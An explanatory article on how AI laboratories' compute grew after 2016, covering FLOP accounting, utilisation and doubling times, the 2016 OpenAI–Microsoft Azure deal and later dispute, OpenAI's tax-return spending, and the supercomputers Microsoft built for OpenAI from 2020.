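# Growth in the computing power of leading AI laboratories since 2016

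## What is being counted when people speak of compute

Compute is the AI industry's word for computing power. In November 2016 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced that it would run most of its large experiments on Microsoft's machines. Ten years later the hardware behind OpenAI and its main rivals (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) is so large that people often measure it in gigawatts, the unit used for power stations. The rate of growth is hard to establish, partly because "compute" can mean the arithmetic that went into a single model, the machines a laboratory can use, or the money it pays for them. These can grow at different rates, so a figure for one is a poor guide to the others.

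### Training, inference and the machines

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. The parameters start out more or less random and the output is gibberish; training finds good values for them. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), compares the output with what it should have been, works back through the network to find which way to shift each parameter to shrink the error (the backward pass), then shifts them all slightly. A training run repeats this loop until the developer stops it and keeps the parameters. For a language model, most of the run is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. A later stage, post-training, shapes how the model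 answers questions and carries out tasks.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers in large tables, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results. An ordinary processor is poorly suited to this because it is built to carry out varied instructions quickly, one after another. An accelerator devotes most of its circuitry to simple arithmetic units that run side by side. The most common accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed to draw computer graphics. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

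A single chip is far too slow to train a large model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. At the low end of both ranges, a single H100 would have needed almost ten thousand years. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the network between them matters nearly as much as the chips do. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together.

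Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the model produces an answer token by token. It needs only the forward pass. Since the backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, inference takes about a third as much per token as training does. But inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the total depends on how many of them there are. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and has its parameters adjusted to favour whatever worked. Much of the computing in such a training run is inference, because the model has to produce the attempts.

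### The units

One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is an amount of work. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, is a speed, and it belongs to a chip or a cluster rather than to a model. (Many texts write "FLOPS" for either, and only the context shows which they mean.)

Training runs involve so many operations that a larger unit is useful. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short study of how fast the largest training runs had been growing, popularised the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which OpenAI rounded to 10²⁰.

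At its peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100 would perform about one petaflop/s-day of computation in a day. In practice this takes two or three H100s, because real workloads achieve only part of a chip's theoretical speed. That share is called utilisation, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* attributes the shortfall mostly to delays in moving data. Memory often cannot deliver numbers as fast as the arithmetic units can process them, results take time to travel between chips, and some work does not divide evenly among thousands of units.

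With utilisation in hand, one can turn a statement about chips into an amount of compute. OpenAI wrote that it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 picture-generating model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day, or of 250 for ten. The V100 has a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 0.3, which gives:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

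Dividing by 8.64 × 10¹⁹ gives about 94 petaflop/s-days. The utilisation figure is uncertain, and if it were 0.5, the result would be two-thirds higher for the same chips running for the same time.

Two counting conventions can also mislead a reader who compares sources. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction. Most studies count this as two FLOP, but some count it as one, which halves their figures for the same work. OpenAI and Epoch AI both count an operation on low-precision numbers the same as one on high-precision numbers, even though a chip can do low-precision operations faster.

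### Three quantities under one name

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model, including both pre-training and post-training. It excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments. When a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch AI includes the compute of that earlier model. Other cases are unclear. For example, Epoch AI raises the question in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) of whether a large model's compute should count towards a smaller model if the large one generated some of the smaller one's training data. Studies of trends mostly follow frontier models, which Epoch AI has defined since 2024 as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

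Capacity is all the computing equipment a laboratory can use at a given time, whether it owns or rents it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their combined speed. Companies are more willing to disclose electrical power than chip counts. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), puts the company's capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The conversion factor changes over time because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a laboratory that triples its power supply has usually more than tripled its computing speed.

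H100-equivalents suit some purposes better than others because they are based on peak arithmetic speed, while a chip that serves users also depends heavily on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI has built a separate index for this use. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their estimated capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks) rose 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from a model of the hardware, and in a check on one real system, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the throughput the model predicted. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide enough to show that a growth figure for capacity is incomplete unless it specifies what the chips are used for.

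Contracted capacity is a different matter again: it is what a laboratory has signed for, including data centres that nobody has built yet.

The compute budget is what a laboratory spends in a year on compute for research, training and serving users. For a laboratory that rents, this is the rental bill, which is much smaller than the cost of building the data centres. The total value of a laboratory's supply contracts can be far larger than its bill for a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and puts the supply deals in the same filing at roughly $800 billion, spread over a decade.

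### How they come apart

A laboratory's computing capacity can triple while its largest training run stays the same size. Suppose a laboratory rents 30,000 H100s for a year. It trains its largest model on 10,000 of them for 90 days and uses the rest for experiments and for serving customers. At 40% utilisation, that run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The next year the laboratory rents 90,000 H100s. Most of the additional chips go to inference because its product has become popular, and the rest go to experiments. It trains its next model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, which again takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

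Now the money. At $2 per chip-hour the first year cost about $526 million. If prices had stayed put, the second would have cost three times that. But Epoch AI reckons that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and if the laboratory gets the benefit, the same computing speed costs 1/1.3 of what it did. The second year's bill is then about $1.2 billion, or 2.3 times the first. (A shortage can push the other way: Epoch AI also notes that the price of a GPU-hour rose by around 30% in early 2026.)

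The compute used for a laboratory's final training run can fall even as its spending on compute for research and development rises. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

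The final training run accounts for a small part of a lab's spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These estimates are uncertain and cover only three companies, but all three are well below half. The rest of the spending went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Shares of FLOP would differ from these shares of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does.

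To get from FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu use a formula that is the ImageGPT calculation run backwards:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with the H100's peak speed, at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, this gives about 94 million chip-hours and a cost near $190 million. The example uses 10²⁶ FLOP because, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models took no more than that, including post-training. This account is second-hand and leaves room for a few larger models, and Anthropic's chips and prices differ from those in the example. But $190 million is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in six months, so even if the estimate were several times too low, the run would still be a small share of that spending.

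### Doubling times and yearly factors

Some writers give growth as a doubling time and others as a factor per year. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, because a year contains 12/d doublings. Conversely, growth by a factor of g a year means a doubling time of 12/log₂(g) months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 5.7x |
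| 9.1 months | 2.5x | 98x |
| 7.6 months | 3x | 243x |
| 6 months | 4x | 1,024x |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 3,125x |
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 200,000x |

The last column shows why small differences in doubling time matter. After five years, a doubling time of 5.2 months gives three times as much compute as one of 6 months. The 3.4 months in the bottom row is the doubling time OpenAI measured in 2018, and 24 months is the usual figure for Moore's law, the long-standing pattern of growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

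Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. This figure refers to the capacity added worldwide each quarter, not to the total in operation or the holdings of any one laboratory.

### Why forecasters count it

Forecasters are drawn to compute because they can count it. OpenAI named better algorithms, data, and compute as the three inputs to progress in AI. Algorithms and data are difficult to track, whereas compute is measured in units that stay the same from year to year. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be better. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities.

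OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre, because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. It thought so because researchers did not know how to spread one training run over an unlimited number of chips, and past a certain point extra machines did little for the model. A company could therefore own an enormous data centre and be unable to use most of it for any one model.

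That choice made sense in 2018 and still underlies most long-run trend lines, but it fits less well now. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute, because the methods had improved. Even in 2018, OpenAI listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose original paper used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. The iGPT-L version of ImageGPT used about a thousand times as much.

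OpenAI has recently proposed a different measure. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants laboratories to compare perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity would reflect gains in efficiency, which a count of FLOP misses. But it would not capture post-training at all, and the scores depend on how each developer splits text into tokens.

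## The 2016 agreement with Microsoft and OpenAI's first compute budget

On 15 November 2016, eleven months after it was founded, OpenAI announced that it would start running most of its large experiments on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft owned the computers and kept them in its own data centres, and OpenAI paid to use them over a network.

In *OpenAI and Microsoft*, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) named Azure as OpenAI's primary cloud platform, citing its Nvidia K80 GPUs, which were connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network, and its plans to offer chips from Nvidia's newer Pascal generation soon. They wrote that OpenAI would use "thousands to tens of thousands of these machines" in the coming months, both to run more experiments and to train larger models. They gave no price or contract length.

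Microsoft announced the same day that these GPU machines would become generally available in December, and named OpenAI among the organisations already using them.

### What OpenAI was to pay

Years later, a lawsuit revealed the sums involved. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its co-chair in 2016, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning their non-profit mission, and the case made many early emails public.

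OpenAI was already doing its research on Amazon's cloud, according to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 described by GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. The deck said that Amazon was providing $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract up for renewal that September. This is Microsoft's account of a competitor's deal, so it may not be exact. According to the deck, Microsoft hoped that outbidding Amazon would bring it a reputation for "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for the launch of its GPU machines, and an audience of developers and start-ups who did not yet use Azure.

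In late August Altman told Musk that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and asked whether Musk minded OpenAI leaving Amazon. Musk slightly preferred Microsoft, though he disliked its marketing department. Altman said Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially marketing commitments, and that its technical offering had not been very good.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the fullest statement of the terms, a draft that Altman sent Musk on 16 September. The draft was a term sheet, a non-binding outline for a later contract. Microsoft would supply computing worth $60 million at its public rates before any discount, and OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years. If OpenAI used less than $10 million worth, it would owe the difference at the end. Microsoft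 would decide where the machines were located. OpenAI would start with a share of a preview cluster in the south-central United States, then get access to further K80 clusters as Microsoft switched them on in the last quarter of 2016 and the first quarter of 2017.

In return, OpenAI would evaluate several Microsoft products, including CNTK, software for building neural networks, and "evangelize" them to other researchers and developers. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would announce the partnership together on stage at a Microsoft conference.

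Musk replied that the offer made him feel nauseous. He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time and let people know about it, but he wanted no contract or duty to promote anything. Altman answered that he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion clause. He explained that OpenAI had originally wanted only donated spare time, but had sought a contract because its researchers wanted more certainty that the machines would be available. Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported that Microsoft was now offering the agreement "for a full $50m", with no promotion required and either side free to end it at any time. Musk accepted, on condition that Microsoft did not use the deal in its active messaging.

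It is not obvious what the $50 million in Teller's email refers to, but it is more likely to be Microsoft's contribution than a sum OpenAI would pay. Altman had called the August offer a $50 million donation, and $60 million of computing for $10 million is also a gift of $50 million. His last message before the new offer said that he would see how much money he could get on Musk's terms, which makes sense only if the money was coming from Microsoft. OpenAI could hardly have afforded to pay $50 million, since it spent $11.2 million in total in 2016, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the organisation's tax returns. GeekWire, in an earlier article on the same exchange, took the $50 million as OpenAI's payment, which would mean that Microsoft had raised its price fivefold in exchange for dropping the marketing. Musk's answer can be read that way, since he wrote that it would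 be worth far more than $50 million not to look like Microsoft's marketing tool.

Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work*, an article on a thread of Microsoft emails from August 2017 to January 2018, also gives the terms as $10 million for $60 million of computing. The two companies probably settled on those terms, but the archive contains no signed contract, and some points remain unclear. Teller's "full $50m" could mean $50 million of computing in total rather than $60 million less a $10 million payment. It is also unclear whether OpenAI still had to pay the difference if it used less than $10 million of computing, since that obligation would conflict with a right to leave at any time.

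Musk had asked for a low-key arrangement, but the companies both published announcements on the same day in November. In its announcement, OpenAI praised Azure's hardware and promised to give Microsoft's engineers feedback.

### How many K80s $60 million could rent

"Tens of thousands of machines" sounds enormous for an organisation with a budget of $11 million, and some arithmetic shows how far the discount could have gone. In its 2018 study of training runs, OpenAI credited a K80 with 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s and assumed a utilisation of 33%. For 10,000 of them that gives:

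10,000 × 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This is 28 petaflop/s, or 28 petaflop/s-days of work per day. If only the amount of arithmetic mattered, a cluster of that size could have trained the original transformer in under five minutes and iGPT-L in three and a half days. By peak speed, the 10,000 K80s equal about 86 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s in 2025.

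$60 million spread evenly over three years, or 26,280 hours, is $2,283 an hour. Dividing this by the hourly list price of a K80 gives the number of K80s that could run continuously. Microsoft's announcement didn't include prices, so the table shows results for several.

| Assumed list price per K80-hour | K80s running nonstop for three years | How long 10,000 K80s could run |
|---|---|---|
| $0.23 | about 10,000 | three years |
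| $0.50 | about 4,600 | 500 days |
| $1.00 | about 2,300 | 250 days |
| $2.00 | about 1,100 | 125 days |

This assumes that OpenAI spent the whole allowance on GPUs. The term sheet also covered ordinary processors, and OpenAI used many of them, so the real numbers would have been lower.

At a dollar or two an hour, the deal could keep one or two thousand K80s running continuously. That matches the lower end of "thousands to tens of thousands" but falls far short of the upper end. However, Brockman and colleagues did not promise continuous use. A laboratory can rent 10,000 GPUs for a week and then return most of them, and with $60 million OpenAI could have done this many times. The word "machines" is also ambiguous. A K80 is a circuit board with two GPU chips, and a cloud provider can divide one server into several virtual machines and rent out each as a separate computer. Ten thousand rented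 machines might contain only 5,000 K80 boards. The announcement is best read as describing the largest number OpenAI expected to use at once, and it is weak evidence of the laboratory's normal capacity.

### Six hundred GPUs

The one internal figure from the following year is much smaller. On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, in an email that he wanted to enlarge "our GPU cluster" from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI (2024) published the email during the legal fight with Musk.

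Sutskever may have been counting only machines that OpenAI owned, excluding those it used on Azure. He priced the expansion as a purchase, at no more than $12 million for the hardware plus $5–6 million to run it over the next year. But a month earlier he had written that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months for its projects to be possible "even in theory", and that it already had enough ordinary processors. He would probably not have written this if he had thousands of K80s available. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was using far fewer GPUs in mid-2017 than the announcement had suggested, and was spending a good part of its Azure allowance on ordinary processors.

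His prices also help to judge the discount. If the $12 million bought the additional 4,400 GPUs and OpenAI spread the cost over three years, each GPU would have cost roughly 25 cents an hour, including running costs. For $60 million to cover 10,000 K80s around the clock, the list price would have had to be 23 cents an hour. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft would have been advertising K80s for about what it cost OpenAI to own a GPU. With the six-to-one discount, OpenAI would have paid 17 cents an hour at a list price of $1, or 33 cents at $2. Renting from Microsoft on these terms would have cost about as much as owning, and OpenAI did not have to find $12 million first.

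Sutskever argued for more hardware because laboratories could now use it to run larger experiments. In his June update, he attributed 95% of progress to running one big experiment quickly rather than many experiments side by side. Until recently, he wrote, extra machines had only let a laboratory run more experiments, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of processors on a single experiment, and could run one a hundred times larger in about the same time. He estimated that this had raised the minimum cluster size needed to compete by a factor of 10 to 100.

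In the July email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He also wrote that DeepMind, which Google also owned, allotted each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for its Go-playing program AlphaGo. Sutskever was guessing about competitors, and he used the figures to argue for a bigger budget. If the figures are roughly right, OpenAI's cluster was less than a hundredth the size of Google Brain's.

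In the same email, Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially every year, but that there was "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He gave no calculation for the $10 billion, but he did state two assumptions. He thought breakthroughs came from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because people lose track of an experiment that runs for longer, so faster hardware would make larger breakthroughs possible. He also expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years.

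The hardware assumption was far too optimistic, at least for single chips. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has about eight times the peak speed of its V100 from 2017. Sutskever's rate would have given a factor of 100,000 over those five years. Laboratories had to get the rest of their growth by buying or renting more chips, and training runs grew from days to months. Sutskever also evidently expected the whole undertaking to be much cheaper than it has been. His figure of $10 billion is barely more than the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025 alone, although he meant the price of hardware and the $9 billion was mostly rent.

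### The Dota 2 request

A program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other, made the shortage urgent. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, largely by having copies of the program play one another. In June 2017 the laboratory was still working on a simplified version with one player on each side. Sutskever reported that every experiment on this version took more than 1,000 processor cores (the independent calculating units in an ordinary processor), and he expected the full game to need at least ten times as much per experiment.

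That month Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, and came away thinking there was a good chance Microsoft would agree. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at the one-on-one game. Nadella sent his congratulations, and Altman followed up with a formal pitch. He wrote that the full game would need "huge amounts of compute", probably around $300 million at Azure's list prices, and that OpenAI could pay for some of it "but not that much".

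Altman's figure of $300 million for one project was five times the whole three-year allowance of 2016. Even at the old six-to-one discount, OpenAI would have paid $50 million, more than the $33 million it took in during 2017. If the $300 million was for the 10,000 servers Musk had asked for, that is $30,000 a server, or about $3.40 an hour for a year of continuous use. Altman may have had a different number of servers in mind, though, and his email as reported did not include how long they would run.

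Microsoft's executives had several reasons to hesitate. They remarked in the same thread on how fast OpenAI had used up its discounted computing under the first deal, but the bigger problem was the price. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". He expected the association with Altman and Musk to help Azure, and thought building at such a scale would be useful practice for Microsoft's own data centres. But according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he also wrote that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of new revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently elsewhere.

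Altman tried again, this time proposing that OpenAI work with Microsoft's Xbox division on games and share its technology in exchange for more support for the Dota research. The division was open to working together but would not cover the research costs. By January 2018 Brett Tanzer, the Azure executive handling the account, had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal.

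Emails from that month show that executives could not see what Microsoft would get out of it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Nadella had written that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he also thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or other customers. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough towards AGI. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, had proposed collaborating on AI that would extend human abilities rather than beat people at games, but sensed little interest.

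The best argument for paying was the risk of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure on the way out. Horvitz's worst case was that OpenAI would leave and share a major innovation with a competitor. Scott granted that OpenAI was quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers, but he doubted that its goodwill was worth the sum it wanted.

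Microsoft eventually declined, and GeekWire reports that OpenAI contracted with Google for the Dota 2 project. Google's lead in computing had previously worried Sutskever. Azure had been OpenAI's primary cloud, but OpenAI had always been allowed to use others.

### What the tax returns show

American non-profits must file a public yearly return, Form 990. OpenAI's returns are the best record of what it paid in these years, although only the 2018 return provides a clear cloud computing figure for the table. The entries for 2016 and 2017 are upper limits. The 2016 entry is total spending minus pay and the smaller named expenses, and the 2017 entry is total spending minus pay.

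| Year | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $7.1 million | at most about $2.4 million |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $15.8 million | at most $12.9 million |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $15.4 million | $30.6 million |

OpenAI's 2018 return lists $30,574,302 in "Cloud Computing Expenses", according to Civic Intelligence's digitised copy, *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. That was 59% of OpenAI's spending that year and twice what it paid its staff. In 2016, pay had been by far its largest cost.

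The return does not show who received the $30.6 million. Its list of the highest-paid contractors includes two law firms and a security company, none of which received more than $368,000. But the discounted Azure deal was supposed to cost OpenAI $10 million over three years, so at least two-thirds of the 2018 bill must have gone to another supplier or to Microsoft on other terms. Google is the obvious candidate because of the Dota contract, though these documents give no figure for it.

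OpenAI's returns show how much it paid for computing but not how many machines it used, so the growth of its bill is not a reliable measure of the growth of its computing. Under the 2016 deal, each dollar bought six dollars' worth of computing at list price. Suppose OpenAI had spent $2 million in one year at that discount and $30 million in a later year at full price. Its bill would have risen fifteenfold, but the list-price value of the computing it received would have risen from $12 million to $30 million, a factor of 2.5. Falling prices and better chips would make the true increase larger than that, as would any discount from Google.

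OpenAI appears never to have bought the large cluster Sutskever had asked for, and it continued to rent computing power. At the end of 2018, all the equipment on its books, including office computers, had cost $1.9 million, while the proposed expansion would have cost up to $12 million.

By then donations were no longer keeping up with the cost of compute. OpenAI took in $50 million in 2018, including $20 million from a gift pledged the year before and paid late, and spent $1.6 million more than it received. It finished the year with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about three and a half weeks of cloud computing at the 2018 rate. Musk had left the board in February, and in December he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Sutskever's $10 billion was two hundred times what OpenAI had taken in that year. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company within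 the non-profit that could accept investors' money. In July Microsoft, which had turned down the Dota request a year and a half before, agreed to invest $1 billion.

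## The clusters Microsoft built for OpenAI from 2019

Under the 2016 deal, OpenAI had rented GPU machines that Microsoft was adding to Azure for any customer to use. In announcing the $1 billion agreement of July 2019, Microsoft (2019) said that the two companies would jointly build new supercomputers in Azure and that OpenAI would move its services there. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology.

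Court documents described by GeekWire include terms that the announcement left out. Microsoft had an option to invest a second billion dollars, and its investment gave it the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Major decisions at OpenAI also needed the approval of investors, weighted by how much each had invested, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the total.

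Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's executives had struggled to see what OpenAI was good for. Competition from Google changed their minds, at least in part. In a June 2019 email, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal and why Microsoft's infrastructure staff would then have to deliver. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to do the work itself. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from its investment if OpenAI succeeded, because OpenAI capped its investors' profits.

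### Why one large model needs its own cluster

A laboratory can run a thousand small experiments on a thousand machines anywhere in a provider's data centres, because the experiments are independent. But training one large model is a single job in which all the chips work on the same parameters and must stay synchronised as those parameters change.

The model is usually too big for one chip. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, and the larger version of Nvidia's V100 had 32 gigabytes of memory, so it takes eleven V100s just to hold them. Engineers therefore split the model into groups of layers and give each group to a different machine, which passes its results to the next. This is called model parallelism. To use more chips, they copy the whole arrangement many times and feed each copy different text, which is called data parallelism. Each copy computes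 slightly different adjustments to the parameters, and the cluster has to average these regularly or the copies will diverge.

The network matters so much because of the averaging. One complete set of adjustments for GPT-3 is again about 350 gigabytes. Sending it once takes 7 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 280 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Over 100,000 rounds of training, the chips would wait eight days with the faster link and nearly eleven months with the slower one. Real clusters wait much less because they divide the traffic among many links and send some of it while the chips are still calculating. But a faster link still reduces the wait, which matters because chips cost as much while waiting for data as they do while working.

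Since every copy waits for the average, the run goes only as fast as its slowest chip, and one broken chip can halt it. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every four hours. The operator has to save the model often and keep spare machines ready. So OpenAI needed thousands of identical chips close together, on a network designed for this traffic and reserved for its use for months at a time. Azure's 2016 machines already had a fast network, but Microsoft had not planned them around one customer's largest job.

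### The machine of May 2020

Ten months later, Microsoft unveiled the first result of the new partnership, a single system in Azure built with OpenAI and exclusively for it. Microsoft said the system had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Altman said OpenAI had been able to ask what its "dream system" would look like, and Microsoft had then built it.

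Microsoft did not name the chip. It was almost certainly the V100, because the paper on GPT-3, published the same month, states that OpenAI trained its models on V100s in a cluster provided by Microsoft. On that assumption the machine had a peak speed of:

10,000 × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

That is about fifteen times the peak of 10,000 of the K80s OpenAI was renting in 2016.

Microsoft itself claimed that the machine was among the world's five fastest supercomputers. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI* notes that nobody had formally submitted it to Top500, the organisation that ranks such machines. Still, the claim is plausible. Top500 tests machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than neural networks need and which a V100 performs at up to 7.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Ten thousand V100s therefore have a combined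 64-bit peak of 78 petaflop/s. Summit, then the top machine and also built from V100s, achieved about three-quarters of its peak in the test. At the same efficiency, OpenAI's machine would have scored about 58 petaflop/s and placed fifth on the November 2019 list, just behind a Chinese machine that scored 61.

### The machines that followed

Microsoft has given far less detail about its later clusters for OpenAI. In January 2023, OpenAI said that the two companies had built "multiple supercomputing systems", which it used to train all its models, but it did not give their sizes (OpenAI, 2023).

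The cluster used to train GPT-4 is usually said to have had 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation after the V100. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which published it in July 2023 without naming its sources. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has confirmed it.

Eagle is better documented, but its connection with OpenAI is weaker. This Azure machine came third in the Top500 ranking of November 2023, with a measured speed of 561 petaflop/s, and Microsoft gave its size as 14,400 H100s. Eagle shows what Microsoft could build in 2023, but the ranking lists a machine's owner and not its customers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI trained anything on it.

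The next row of the table covers the machines used to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI said it trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but the number of chips is Epoch AI's estimate, and the chips may have been in more than one building.

The last row covers Fairwater, Microsoft's name for a new type of data centre designed to work as one large computer. In September 2025 Microsoft announced the first site, in Wisconsin, with "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and planned to open it in early 2026. Two months later it announced a second site in Atlanta and a dedicated fibre network linking the two so that they could share a training run. Microsoft intends these sites for its own AI teams and other customers as well as for OpenAI.

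| Date | Machine | Chips | Peak speed, FLOP/s | Origin of the figures | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Supercomputer for OpenAI | 10,000 GPUs, probably V100 | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | Microsoft; chip type inferred from the GPT-3 paper | High |
| 2022 | Cluster for GPT-4 | about 25,000 A100 | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | Press report (SemiAnalysis) | Medium |
| November 2023 | Eagle | 14,400 H100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Microsoft; speed test by Top500 rules | High for the size, low for use by OpenAI |
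| 2024 | Cluster or clusters for GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100 | 4–10 × 10¹⁹ | Outside estimate (Epoch AI) | Low to medium |
| 2025–2026 | Fairwater, Wisconsin | "hundreds of thousands" of GB200 | at least 5 × 10²⁰ | Microsoft, as a plan | Low for the number, and OpenAI is only one of the users |

The speeds in the table are theoretical peaks for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, calculated from the number of chips. Fairwater's speed is based on 200,000 GPUs, the smallest number that "hundreds of thousands" could mean, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

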